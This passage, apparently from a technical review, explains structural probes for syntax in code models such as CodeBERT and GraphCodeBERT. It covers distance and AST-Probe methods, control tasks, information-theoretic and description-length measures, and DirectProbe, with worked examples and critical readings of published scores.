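Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, built their probe on the fact that trees and vector spaces both define a distance between any two points. If a model stored a sentence's tree in its hidden vectors, the distance between two words' vectors might indicate the number of edges between those words in the tree. Raw distances are unlikely to work because a hidden vector also encodes a word's identity, meaning and position, and differences in any of these increase the distance. The probe is therefore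 a matrix B that keeps the information relevant to the tree and shrinks the rest.

To train it, researchers run a program through the model, whose own weights stay fixed, and take the hidden vector hᵢ of every token *i* at one layer. For every pair of tokens they compute the squared distance after multiplication by B:

d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

In words, they subtract one vector from the other, multiply the difference by B, square each number in the result and add up the squares. They then compare this value with the tree distance d_T(i, j) and adjust B, step by step, to reduce the total error over all the training programs:

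loss = Σ over programs *c* of (1/|c|²) · Σ over *i*, *j* of | d_T(i, j) − d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² |

Here |c| is the number of tokens in the program. A program has |c|² ordered pairs of tokens, so dividing by |c|² stops long programs from dominating the sum. Each layer has its own matrix B, which is used for every program. In Hewitt and Manning's main experiments, B is square, so it has 589,824 entries for vectors of 768 numbers.

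For `if a == b: return a`, the probe should reproduce these 21 tree distances:

| | `a` | `==` | `b` | `:` | `return` | `a` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `if` | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| `a` | | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| `==` | | | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| `b` | | | | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| `:` | | | | | 4 | 4 |
| `return` | | | | | | 2 |

The two occurrences of `a` are the same name, but the first is 2 edges from `==` and the second is 5, so the hidden vectors must contain context.

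### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning found that the probe consistently did better with squared distances than with ordinary ones, and geometry suggests why. Suppose a word has three direct neighbours in a dependency tree. Each neighbour is 1 edge from the word and 2 edges from the other neighbours. With ordinary distances, a point that is 1 away from two others, themselves 2 apart, must lie exactly halfway between them. The word would have to lie halfway between every pair of neighbours, which is impossible if the three neighbours are distinct points. With squared distances, the neighbours need to be only √2 apart. This works if the word is in the corner of a room and its neighbours are one metre away along the three edges of the room that meet there.

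The same construction works for any tree. Each edge gets its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and each node sits one unit along every edge on its path from the root. Two nodes differ by one unit in the direction of each edge between them, so by Pythagoras's theorem their squared distance is the number of those edges. In the running example, the first `a` lies one unit along the edge to `comparison` and one along the edge from there to `a`, while `if` lies one unit along its own edge. They differ in three directions, so their squared distance is 3, as in the table. An exact arrangement of *n* tokens needs *n* − 1 dimensions, so the seven tokens here need six.

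A hidden vector of 768 numbers therefore has ample room for the tree of a short program. Experiments have to establish whether a model arranges its vectors this way, and the test is demanding because the same matrix B has to reveal the arrangement in every program.

### Getting from distances to a tree

For English, two words at distance 1 are joined by an edge, so a researcher can recover the tree from the distances by connecting all the words with the links that have the smallest total distance, the minimum spanning tree. No two code tokens are closer than 2, so this justification, which Wan and colleagues also give for using distances on code, does not carry over directly. The distances still determine the shape of the tree, but not which node is the root. For example, `a`, `==` and `b` are 2 apart from one another, and any other token is equally far from all three, so they must be siblings.

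Hewitt and Manning's second probe could help with this. It uses a matrix B, trained so that the squared length of a word's mapped vector, ‖Bhᵢ‖², approximates the word's depth, the number of edges between it and the root. With vectors from layer 7 of BERT-base, it identified the root word in 88 per cent of English sentences. The root of a code tree is not a token, but the tokens' depths would show where it belongs. Wan and colleagues used only the distance probe and scored the distances without rebuilding trees from them.

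Both studies restrict the probe to a linear map. Hewitt and Manning expected a deeper network to recover trees more accurately, but they wanted to test the strict claim that tree distance is a property of the vector space as a whole. Wan and colleagues call their probe "relative simple" and suggest a deep network as a future improvement. A deep network would raise the scores but make them harder to interpret, because it can do more of the parsing itself. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a post explaining the method, Hewitt warns that even a simple probe tests only whether a model encodes a phenomenon in a form the probe can extract.

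### Results for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT

Wan and colleagues trained their probes on programs of up to 100 tokens. For scoring, they followed the English study: they averaged the Spearman correlations of programs of the same length, then averaged over all lengths from 5 to 50 tokens. The results therefore describe short pieces of code. For Python they were:

| Vectors | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
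| CodeBERT, input embeddings | 0.60 |
| CodeBERT, layer 1 | 0.69 |
| CodeBERT, layer 5 | 0.85 |
| GraphCodeBERT, layer 5 | 0.86 |

Input embeddings are the vectors that enter the first layer, before attention has moved any information between tokens. They reach 0.60, about 70 per cent of the best CodeBERT score. The first layer adds 0.09, and the next four add 0.16.

Word order probably explains much of the 0.60. Tokens that are far apart in the text tend to be far apart in the tree, and a Transformer's input vectors include each token's position. In the running example, the number of steps between two tokens in the text has a Spearman correlation of 0.52 with their tree distance, with no model involved. Token identity must help too, since `return` usually sits deeper in the tree than `def`.

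Wan and colleagues report neither a score for word order alone nor one for a network with random weights. The English study has both:

| English vectors | Spearman correlation | Edges recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Word order only | 0.58 | 48.9% |
| Untrained layer over word embeddings | 0.73 | 59.8% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 0.85 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 0.86 | 82.5% |

The untrained layer is a recurrent network with random weights, which mixes information from neighbouring words. It reaches 0.73, so comparing 0.85 only with the input embeddings can exaggerate how much a model has learned. The 2022 results do not show what a randomly initialised CodeBERT would score on this test.

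Differences between models look smaller in correlation than in the share of edges recovered, which is in the last column. BERT-base's correlation is only 0.12 higher than the untrained layer's, but BERT-base recovers 20 percentage points more of the edges. Even with a correlation of 0.85, it gets a fifth of the edges wrong. There is no edge-recovery figure for code.

A probe can score well on a program while recovering little of its tree. Suppose a probe mapped the first five tokens of the running example to one point and `return a` to another. It would predict either zero or one fixed distance for every pair, and it would recover none of the structure inside the comparison. The Spearman correlation would still be 0.90, because every pair that crosses from the header to the body is 4 or 5 edges apart and every other pair is 2 or 3. This shortcut would score lower on longer programs, which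 have more levels, but the example shows how much the score depends on the coarse division of a program into parts. A score of 0.85 is therefore good evidence that CodeBERT's vectors reflect this division, and weaker evidence that they reflect the small groups inside a statement.

GraphCodeBERT's lead over CodeBERT is only 0.01 in the table, or 0.02 if CodeBERT's score is the 84 per cent given in the text. The lead appears in every layer and in Java and PHP as well as Python, so it may well be real. Wan and colleagues infer that building syntax into the training helps, but GraphCodeBERT's additional training used data flow, not syntax trees.

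### Encoding a whole tree in three lists

Hernández López and colleagues designed AST-Probe to recover labels as well as groups, because distances between tokens don't encode labels. The result is a complete syntax tree that they can compare with the parser's.

They first turn the tree into three lists. The split heights described earlier give the groups. A second list gives each gap between neighbouring tokens the label of the lowest node that joins them. A third holds the labels that lone tokens such as `break` take over from the nodes above them. For `if a == b: return a`, the first two lists are:

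| Gap | `if` – `a` | `a` – `==` | `==` – `b` | `b` – `:` | `:` – `return` | `return` – `a` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split height | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Label | if_statement | comparison | none | none | none | block + return_statement |

Three gaps have no label because their nodes exist only to make the tree binary. The third list has seven entries, all empty here. If the line ended in `break` instead of `return a`, the entry for `break` would be "block + break_statement".

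To rebuild the tree, the algorithm still cuts at the largest split height first, but now gives each node the label of the gap where it cut. Single tokens take their labels from the third list. The algorithm then removes each nameless node, attaches its children to the node above, and expands merged labels such as "block + return_statement" back into a chain of nodes. In the example, the `if_statement` gets back its four children, and the rebuilt tree matches the parser's.

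No information is lost in either direction, so a probe that predicted all three lists correctly would have recovered the exact syntax tree.

### How AST-Probe predicts the lists

AST-Probe also multiplies hidden vectors by a matrix B, but the rows of B must have length 1 and be at right angles to each other. B therefore keeps the part of each vector that lies in a chosen subspace, a flat slice through the 768-dimensional space, and drops the rest. Hernández López and colleagues call this the syntactic subspace. Unlike the distance probe's matrix, B cannot stretch some directions and shrink others. In their main experiments the subspace has 128 dimensions, so B has 98,304 entries.

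The probe computes all three lists from the projected vectors. For each gap, it subtracts the projected vectors of the two neighbouring tokens. The squared length of the difference is the split height. The gap's label is the one whose learned vector has the largest dot product with the difference. For the third list, the probe chooses a label for each token in the same way, comparing the token's own projected vector with another set of label vectors.

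Training minimises the sum of three losses and a penalty. Because only the order of the split heights matters, the first is a ranking loss. For every pair of gaps *i* and *j*, it is

max(0, 1 − sign(tᵢ − tⱼ) · (pᵢ − pⱼ))

where *t* is the true split height and *p* the predicted one. Take the first two gaps of the example, with true heights of 4 and 2. Predictions of 5.0 and 3.2 are in the right order with more than 1 between them, so the loss is 0. Predictions of 3.5 and 3.1 are in the right order but too close, and the loss is 0.6. Predictions of 3.0 and 3.5 are in the wrong order, and the loss rises to 1.5.

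The loss is stricter than recovering the tree requires, because it also compares gaps on opposite sides of a cut, and their relative order does not change the tree. This may make training harder, but the final score depends only on the rebuilt tree.

The other two losses are for the two lists of labels. Each is the negative logarithm of the share that a softmax over the dot products assigns to the correct label, so a share of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a share of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. The penalty, ‖BBᵀ − I‖², grows as the rows of B move further from unit length and from right angles to one another. Its weight of 5 keeps B very close to a true projection but doesn't guarantee that B is exactly one.

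### Labelled trees from seven sets of vectors

Hernández López and colleagues used programs from CodeSearchNet in Python, JavaScript and Go, with 20,000 per language for training, 2,000 for validation and 4,000 for testing. They trained a separate probe for every layer of every model.

They scored the rebuilt trees by F1 over labelled groups. A group counts as correct only if it has the right label, the right first token and the right last token. The running example has four: the `if_statement`, the comparison, the `block` and the `return_statement`. If a rebuilt tree had all four in the right places but called the comparison an assignment, precision and recall would both be 0.75. This is a much harder test than ranking distances. The table gives the F1 of each model's best layer:

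| Vectors | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.755 | 0.720 | 0.822 |
| CodeBERT | 0.751 | 0.719 | 0.813 |
| CodeT5 (encoder only) | 0.702 | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| RoBERTa (English only) | 0.684 | 0.658 | 0.765 |
| CodeBERTa (6 layers) | 0.668 | 0.646 | 0.785 |
| CodeBERT with randomly initialised layers | 0.371 | 0.364 | 0.469 |
| CodeBERT's input embeddings | 0.357 | 0.366 | 0.459 |

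The row for randomly initialised layers supplies a baseline that the 2022 distance probe lacked. The baseline network keeps CodeBERT's trained input embeddings but has random weights in all 12 layers. Its vectors mix information from different tokens, but training did not shape the mixing. The random layers add 0.014 to the score of the input embeddings in Python and nothing in JavaScript. CodeBERT's trained layers double the score. Hernández López and colleagues take this as proof that informative vectors alone are not enough for the probe to learn to parse.

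Even so, the probe reaches about half of CodeBERT's F1 without context. It works on pairs of neighbouring tokens, and a pair is often enough to identify the node that joins them. For example, `return` followed by a name is a return statement in almost any program. The input embeddings and the trained models both do best in Go, so Go's trees are probably easier for the probe, and the higher scores don't mean that the models represent Go better.

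An F1 of 0.75 does not quite support the abstract's claim to "prove the existence of a syntactic subspace" containing a language's syntactic information. Roughly a quarter of the groups in an average rebuilt tree are wrong, while an ordinary parser gets all of them right. Hernández López and colleagues leave a breakdown of the errors by node type to later work, so it is unclear whether the models fail on rare constructions, on long-distance groupings or on labels.

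GraphCodeBERT leads CodeBERT by 0.003 in Python, 0.001 in JavaScript and 0.008 in Go. Hernández López and colleagues decline to call either model better, which is more cautious than the conclusion drawn from a similar gap on the distance probe.

### The score of a model trained on English

RoBERTa's training data consisted of books and the English Wikipedia, according to Hernández López and colleagues, yet the probe recovers labelled Python trees from its vectors with an F1 of 0.684. In Python and JavaScript it even beats CodeBERTa, which learned from code. (CodeBERTa has half as many layers, so the comparison does not show that English is better training for Python.)

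RoBERTa is the right model to compare with CodeBERT because the two share an architecture and CodeBERT's training started from RoBERTa's weights. In Python, CodeBERT's F1 is 0.380 higher than that of the random layers, and RoBERTa's is 0.313 higher. RoBERTa, which was trained on English, therefore achieves 82 per cent of CodeBERT's gain in Python, 83 per cent in JavaScript and 86 per cent in Go. Only the remaining gain, 0.067 in Python, can plausibly be attributed to training on code.

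A model of English such as RoBERTa may help to parse Go because it has learned patterns that apply to any structured text, such as matching brackets, recognizing repeated words and treating punctuation as a boundary. Many keywords are also English words with similar meanings, and RoBERTa had probably seen a little code, since Wikipedia's articles on programming contain snippets. The probe is then trained on 20,000 parsed programs, from which it can learn how these general features correspond to the nodes of a particular grammar.

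Nothing in RoBERTa's training required it to learn the category `return_statement`. The probe learns the labels during its own training and attaches them to distinctions already present in the vectors. A raw F1 of 0.75 is therefore a poor measure of how much Python grammar CodeBERT has learned. The difference between a code model and an otherwise identical English model is more informative, and it is much smaller than the difference from random layers that the paper emphasises.

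### The size of the syntactic subspace

Hernández López and colleagues measured how many dimensions the tree information occupies by training probes on the best layer of each model, with subspaces of 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 512 dimensions. In all the models and languages, F1 rose, peaked between 64 and 128 dimensions, and then fell. They conclude that syntax takes up between 8.3 and 16.7 per cent of the 768 dimensions.

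The rise occurs because a subspace of 8 dimensions is too small to represent the distinctions that the tree requires. The fall is harder to explain, since a subspace of 512 dimensions can contain all the directions of a smaller one and so cannot hold less information about syntax.

Because B is restricted to a projection, it cannot shrink any direction within its subspace. Each extra dimension therefore adds its differences to the distances, whether or not they relate to syntax. Suppose two neighbouring tokens differ by 1 unit in the directions that reflect the tree and by 3 units in the directions that reflect their names. In a small syntactic subspace, their squared distance is 1. In the whole space it is 1² + 3² = 10, and the probe predicts a high split height where the tree has a low one. At 768 dimensions, B can only rotate the space, so all distances stay the same as in the raw vectors.

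Hewitt and Manning ran the same experiment without the restriction. For English, accuracy stopped rising at 64 or 128 dimensions but did not fall at higher dimensions, because an unrestricted matrix can shrink directions that don't help. The decline in the code study thus reflects the design of the probe. Hernández López and colleagues use this decline to explain why the trees induced in 2022 from whole hidden vectors, without a projection, were poor.

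The estimate needs some caution because it gives only the number of dimensions at which this probe does best, where the benefit of more syntactic information balances the harm from everything else. A model could spread further information about syntax thinly over many more dimensions. The similarity of the estimates is also suspicious. Hewitt and Manning found it curious that three English models needed about the same number of dimensions, although one has vectors of 768 numbers and the other two have vectors of 1,024. The task may be part of the reason. An exact arrangement of *n* words takes *n* − 1 dimensions, so 64 are enough for any sentence of up to 65 words, and few sentences are longer. AST-Probe predicts only an order for neighbouring gaps, so the same arithmetic doesn't apply, but its estimate could also depend on both what predicting the three lists requires and how the models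 store syntax.

### The layers where the tree appears

AST-Probe recovered trees best from layer 5 of CodeBERT and layer 4 or 5 of GraphCodeBERT, depending on the language. For CodeT5, the best layers were 6 to 8. Wan and colleagues also found the highest correlation in layer 5 of both their models. Tree information was therefore easiest to extract from the middle of the network in both studies, even though their probes used different targets and measures.

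A single score for each layer does not show the order in which the parts of a tree form. Small groups might form first and combine into statements later, or the outline of the program might form first. *Derivational Probing* (2025) studies this order in English, using 50,000 single-clause sentences such as "The concert caused a major stir." The large-scale structure of this sentence is the set of links between the verb "caused" and the words that depend directly on it. The small-scale structures are the phrases "The concert" and "a major stir".

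For each layer, the method forms a weighted average of a word's vectors from the input up to that layer and trains a distance probe on it. It builds the minimum spanning tree and calculates the share of correct edges separately for each kind of structure. It then summarises where the improvement happened:

expected layer = Σ ℓ · (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ − 1)) / Σ (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ − 1))

where S(ℓ) is the share of correct edges at layer ℓ. If the share rose from 20 per cent at the input to 50, 70 and 80 per cent at layers 1, 2 and 3, the gains would be 30, 20 and 10 points. The expected layer would be (1 × 30 + 2 × 20 + 3 × 10) / 60, or about 1.7.

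In both sizes of BERT, the phrases had lower expected layers than the links to the verb, so the structure seems to form from the bottom up. In GPT-2, a left-to-right model, the two had similar expected layers. This difference matters for code because CodeBERT resembles BERT, while most current code generators resemble GPT-2.

*Derivational Probing* also connects the timing to errors. It tested whether BERT-base and BERT-large preferred the grammatical version of 1,000 sentences, such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", over a version with "avoids". The links to the verb tended to form too early when BERT-base failed and too late when BERT-large failed. The paper infers that there is an optimal time for integrating the overall structure. However, the comparison rests on 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the timing differed in opposite directions.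 The paper also acknowledges that word meanings may have influenced the probes. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, one probe's score fell by 15.4 percentage points on grammatical but meaningless sentences.

The method cannot be applied directly to code because it scores edges between words, and every edge in a code tree connects to an inner node, which has no vector. AST-Probe can avoid this problem because its labelled groups include both small ones, such as comparisons, and large ones, such as whole `if` statements. Separate F1 scores for each group size at each layer would show whether CodeBERT also builds up program structure from small groups to large ones.

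### Probing small networks that receive the tree

*DeepCodeProbe* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) adapts AST-Probe to four small networks that are not Transformers. AST-NN and FuncGNN detect duplicated code, while SummarizationTF and CodeSumDRL write short descriptions of functions. Unlike CodeBERT, which has to discover a program's structure, these networks receive it as input. FuncGNN receives the control flow graph, which shows the order in which statements can run, and the other three receive the syntax tree. The probe therefore tests how much of this structure the networks preserve internally.

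AST-Probe's binary trees would have produced lists with thousands of entries for networks whose inputs can have as few as 128 entries. Majdinasab and colleagues kept the three lists but changed what they contain. The first gives each node's position, counting level by level from the top of the tree. The second gives each node's children, or its connections in a control flow graph. The third gives each node's label as the network encodes it.

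| Network | Positions | Children or connections | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST-NN (Java) | 8.3% | 8.1% | 8.7% |
| SummarizationTF | 13.8% | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| CodeSumDRL | 41.6% | 33.9% | 28.1% |
| FuncGNN | 43.4% | 98.5% | 39.3% |

They conclude that none of the four can represent the full syntax of a programming language, either because the networks are too small or because their tasks do not require it. FuncGNN's 98.5 per cent stands out, and they connect it with the network's task of estimating how many edits would turn one graph into another. Another, simpler reason is that they probed the layer that receives the connections as its input.

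The low scores are difficult to interpret because the lists are so different from AST-Probe's. In the procedure for AST-NN, the positions are numbered from 1 to the number of statements. This list records the program's length but nothing about its shape, so failing to predict it does not indicate that syntax is missing. The accuracy of 8 per cent is also not comparable with CodeBERT's F1 of 0.75, although the paper contrasts the small networks with probes of large language models that have scored above 80 per cent.

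Majdinasab and colleagues then made the task easier. They dropped the positions, asked only whether each node has any children, and used the plain label from the syntax tree. For AST-NN in Java, accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent on children and 61.3 per cent on labels. For SummarizationTF it rose to 73.6 and 61.0 per cent, while CodeSumDRL gained only a few points, ending at 43.2 and 32.0. They read this as evidence that small networks learn an abstraction of the syntax, which is enough for the tasks they were trained for. But if most nodes have children, a probe that always answered yes would do well without using the network at all. They report neither the score of such a probe nor the accuracy of their own probe on untrained versions of the networks.

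## What a successful probe does and does not show

Graichen and colleagues reviewed 147 probing studies of natural language and found that 85 per cent had recovered syntactic information from the model's vectors. The success rate hardly varied between types of construction, although models handle some constructions much better than others. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence by itself, partly because the probe is also a trained model. On a network with random layers, AST-Probe still reached half the score it reached on CodeBERT, so it must have learned some of the parsing from its own 20,000 training programs.

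Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the hidden vectors preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Its accuracy then reflects the probe more than the model.

### Control tasks

To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang pair the real task with a meaningless one, which they call a control task. One of their real tasks is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe gives each English word one of 45 labels such as noun or verb. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. In `if a == b: return a`, for example, `if` might get label 12, `==` label 31 and both occurrences of `a` label 7. Grammar is no help here. The probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. The difference between the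 two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, an English model older than BERT. These are some of their results, in per cent:

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
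| Part of speech, network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Parent word, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Parent word, network with 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The linear probe and the large network do equally well on the real tagging task. But the network can also memorise almost all the random labels, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3 per cent accuracy. Cutting the hidden units from 1,000 to 10 lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and makes the network much more selective. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably help.

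The last two rows are closer to structural probing, because the probe has to find each word's parent in the dependency tree. In the control version, each word always points to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The large network did slightly better on this arbitrary task than on the real one. Even the bilinear probe had a selectivity of only 6.6. Like the distance probe, it compares two vectors through a single matrix, so the distance probe's simple form does not guarantee that it is selective.

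Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes tagged words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but selectivity was higher in the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because the first layer makes it easier to tell which word a vector belongs to. Layer 5 of CodeBERT was best for recovering trees on raw scores, but a similar correction could favour a different layer.

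Control tasks that assign each distinct token a fixed random label are less informative for code. Programmers often invent names, and a probe can't learn the random label of a name that isn't in its training data. If a fifth of the tokens in the test programs are new names, control accuracy can't be much above 80 per cent. Selectivity, the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task, would therefore look high even for a probe that memorised every label in its training data.

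A control based on word order would suit code better, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers a possible template. Its probes predict which hidden vectors from a model's written-out reasoning recover the right answer when patched into another run. Earlier vectors do so more often, so a probe might succeed by detecting only a vector's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

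The same method would work for tree distances. In the running example, five pairs of tokens are two steps apart in the text, and their tree distances are 3, 2, 3, 5 and 4. One could shuffle these values among the five pairs, then do the same for the pairs at each of the other text distances. This preserves the link between text distance and tree distance but removes all other information about the tree. A probe that did equally well on the shuffled distances would have learned only word order. CodeBERT's input embeddings may have scored 0.60 for this reason.

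*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, still presents high selectivity as a sign that a model encodes a property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this interpretation. Its probe, which uses a prompt in place of a separate classifier, scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points less than on real part-of-speech tagging. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The control score was probably high because the random labels still depend on the word, and the vectors encode which word it is. Low selectivity can therefore mean either that the probe can memorise a lot or that the vectors make words easy to recognise.

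### The tokens already determine the tree

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, think it is a mistake to restrain probes at all. In their view, a probe should estimate the mutual information between a property T and the vectors R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, before seeing the vectors, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Researchers cannot compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average loss, −log₂ of the probability it assigns to the correct answer, is never smaller than H(T | R). Subtracting any probe's average loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the vectors carry about the property.

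Suppose a token's parent is one of four equally common types of node, so the initial uncertainty about its type is 2 bits. A weak probe that always gives the right type a probability of 0.5 leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the vectors contain at least 1 bit of information about the type. A stronger probe that gives it 0.9 leaves 0.15 bits, so the same vectors contain at least 1.85 bits. Both figures are lower bounds, so the higher one is closer to the true amount. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend whichever probe performs best, however complex. In their work on code, Majdinasab and colleagues instead want a probe to have far fewer parameters than the network it examines.

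A model computes its hidden vectors from the input, and computation can lose information about the input but cannot add any. The vectors therefore contain at most as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, and exactly as much if no two inputs produce the same vectors.

This objection is even stronger for code than for English. An English sentence can have more than one possible tree. In "I saw the man with the telescope", for example, either person might have the telescope. A parser assigns exactly one tree to a valid program, so the tokens fully determine the tree. In Python, this holds only if the tokens include line breaks and indentation, because otherwise a call that follows an `if` block could belong inside the block or after it. A probe that read the tokens off CodeBERT's input embeddings and passed them to an ordinary parser would recover every tree without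 using the model's layers. Measured in bits, CodeBERT, RoBERTa and a network with random layers all contain the same information about syntax, so AST-Probe's scores of 0.751 for trained layers and 0.371 for random layers must reflect something other than the amount of information.

Allowing the probe only two vectors at a time stops it from parsing the program from input embeddings, since no parser can work from two tokens. But in an encoder, even one with random layers, each vector depends on the whole input, and two different programs will almost never produce exactly the same vector. In principle, a single vector is therefore enough to identify the program and its tree. No real probe could exploit this, because it would need something like a table of all possible programs. Left-to-right models are a partial exception because the vector of an opening `if` is the same whatever follows, so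 it cannot determine the rest of the tree.

Pimentel and colleagues propose measuring a gain instead:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

The control function c removes some of the information from the vectors. In the experiments it keeps only the identity of the word, so the gain is what context adds. For part-of-speech tagging, BERT had a higher estimate than the control in only five of eleven languages, because most words nearly always have the same part of speech. For labelling the links of a dependency tree, BERT contained at most 12 per cent more information than the control. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that controlling the vectors in this way is equivalent to controlling the labels, as in a control task, if the control is random.

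AST-Probe's comparison with CodeBERT's input embeddings resembles a gain, since those embeddings contain no context from other tokens. But a gain cannot measure what training contributed, because layers with random weights also mix in context and, in theory, preserve as much of it as trained layers do.

### How easily a probe can find the tree

Training changes how easily a probe can extract the tree. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that ease of extraction needs a formal definition, and Voita and Titov (2020) provide one in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They measure the length of the shortest message that could communicate all the labels to someone who already has the vectors.

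Imagine that Ann and Bob both have the hidden vectors of 1,000 tokens, and that Ann also has a label for each token. There are four equally common labels, so sending them all without using the vectors would take 2,000 bits. Instead, Ann sends a first batch in full. Both of them train the same probe on this batch and use its predictions to shorten the next one, since a label that the probe gives a probability of p costs only −log₂ p bits. They then retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue. The total length is

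L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(batch *i* + 1 | its vectors, probe trained on batches 1 to *i*)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first batch and K the number of different labels. Take two imaginary sets of vectors and batches of 100, 400 and 500 labels:

| | First 100 labels | Next 400 | Last 500 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors that make the labels easy to learn | 200 bits | 200 bits | 100 bits | 500 bits |
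| Vectors that make the labels hard to learn | 200 bits | 600 bits | 100 bits | 900 bits |

The probe reaches the same final accuracy with both sets, but the second requires a longer message because the probe needs many more examples to learn from it. Memorising random labels also requires a long message, since Ann has to send each word's label before the probe can learn it. Voita and Titov returned to Hewitt and Liang's tasks with a large network probe that had shown low selectivity. They argue that researchers do not have to tune the probe first if they measure description length instead of accuracy.

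This measure would apply directly to the labels that AST-Probe predicts. The most useful comparison would be between CodeBERT and RoBERTa, because the difference in message length would show how much easier the syntax tree is to find after training on code.

How easily information can be extracted still depends on the kind of probe. A probe with a built-in Python parser could encode the labels in a short message even from the input embeddings. A good reason to prefer linear probes is that every attention head multiplies the hidden vectors by matrices to get its queries, keys and values. If a matrix can extract some information from layer 5, the heads in layer 6 could extract it too, but the probe's success doesn't show that they do.

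### Nonsense words and renamed variables

A probe may also succeed by using word meanings instead of syntax. In "The chef ate the soup", anyone who knows what chefs and soup are can guess how the words are related without knowing any grammar. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell therefore tested probes on what they call Jabberwocky sentences, which are grammatical but meaningless.

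Maudslay and Cotterell trained two probes on ordinary English and tested them on nonsense sentences containing invented words. Both probes did worse on the nonsense, whether they used vectors from BERT, GPT-2 or RoBERTa. For one probe, the share of tree edges recovered fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points. They conclude that the probes had been using clues from meaning and do not isolate syntax. But invented words are unusual input for the language models too, so the vectors may encode less grammar. The drop alone does not show how much is due to the probes' reliance on meaning and how much to the vectors.

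For code, the equivalent test would rename variables and functions. `if blick == dorf: return blick` has the same tree as `if a == b: return a`. But names are often clues to structure. `self` usually appears in a list of parameters or before a dot, `i` often follows `for`, and a name like `is_valid` probably belongs to a condition.

A good version of the test would replace names with ordinary but unrelated words in one set of programs and with invented words in another. If scores fell in both, the probe was probably relying on what the original names suggested. If they fell only for invented words, unfamiliar vectors would better explain the drop. The replacements should also have the same number of subwords as the original names, because the studies average the vectors of a name's subwords. Scores may well fall less than in English, since brackets, colons and keywords mark so much of a program's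 structure.

### Clusters instead of a classifier

*DirectProbe* (2021), by Yichu Zhou and Vivek Srikumar, presents a method that avoids choosing a probe by not training one. The method starts with each labelled vector as its own cluster and merges nearby clusters that have the same label, unless the merged region would overlap a cluster with a different label. It then gives each new vector the label of the nearest cluster.

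The number of clusters shows how the labels are arranged. If there are as many clusters as labels, flat boundaries can separate the labels. Suppose the vectors were points on a line, with sibling pairs at 1 and 2 and non-sibling pairs at 5 and 6. The method would end with two clusters, and a single cut would separate them. If there were another sibling pair at 9, merging it with the first two would create a cluster that overlapped the non-siblings. The method would therefore end with three clusters, and no single cut could separate siblings from non-siblings.

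Anand and colleagues applied DirectProbe to code models. They took pairs of tokens in which the first was a Python keyword and tested whether the vectors could be used to predict the distance between the tokens in the syntax tree, from 2 to 6. The five distances were equally common, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20. In the last layer of GraphCodeBERT, accuracy fell from 0.84 at distance 2 to 0.57 at distance 6. When the second token had to be an identifier, accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.49.

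The identifier result matters to Anand and colleagues' argument because a small change in distance can reflect a real difference in grammar. The distance from `if` to `a` is 2 in `if a:` but 3 in `if a == b:`. A function's name, its parameters and its parameters with default values are at distances of 2, 3 and 4 from `def`. Anand and colleagues conclude that the hidden vectors do not contain enough information to tell such structures apart. That conclusion is too strong, because the accuracies are two to four times the level of guessing, though errors are frequent.

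The models did better on data flow between identifiers. GraphCodeBERT's last layer scored 0.94 when one variable's value came from another, 0.93 when it was computed from another, and 0.71 when there was no link. The first kind of link usually joins two occurrences of the same name, and the second usually joins names in the same assignment, so matching names and proximity could account for much of the accuracy. A harder test would include `a = 1`, `a = 2` and `f(a)` in sequence, where the last `a` gets its value from the second line, not the first.

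### Whether the encoding is linear

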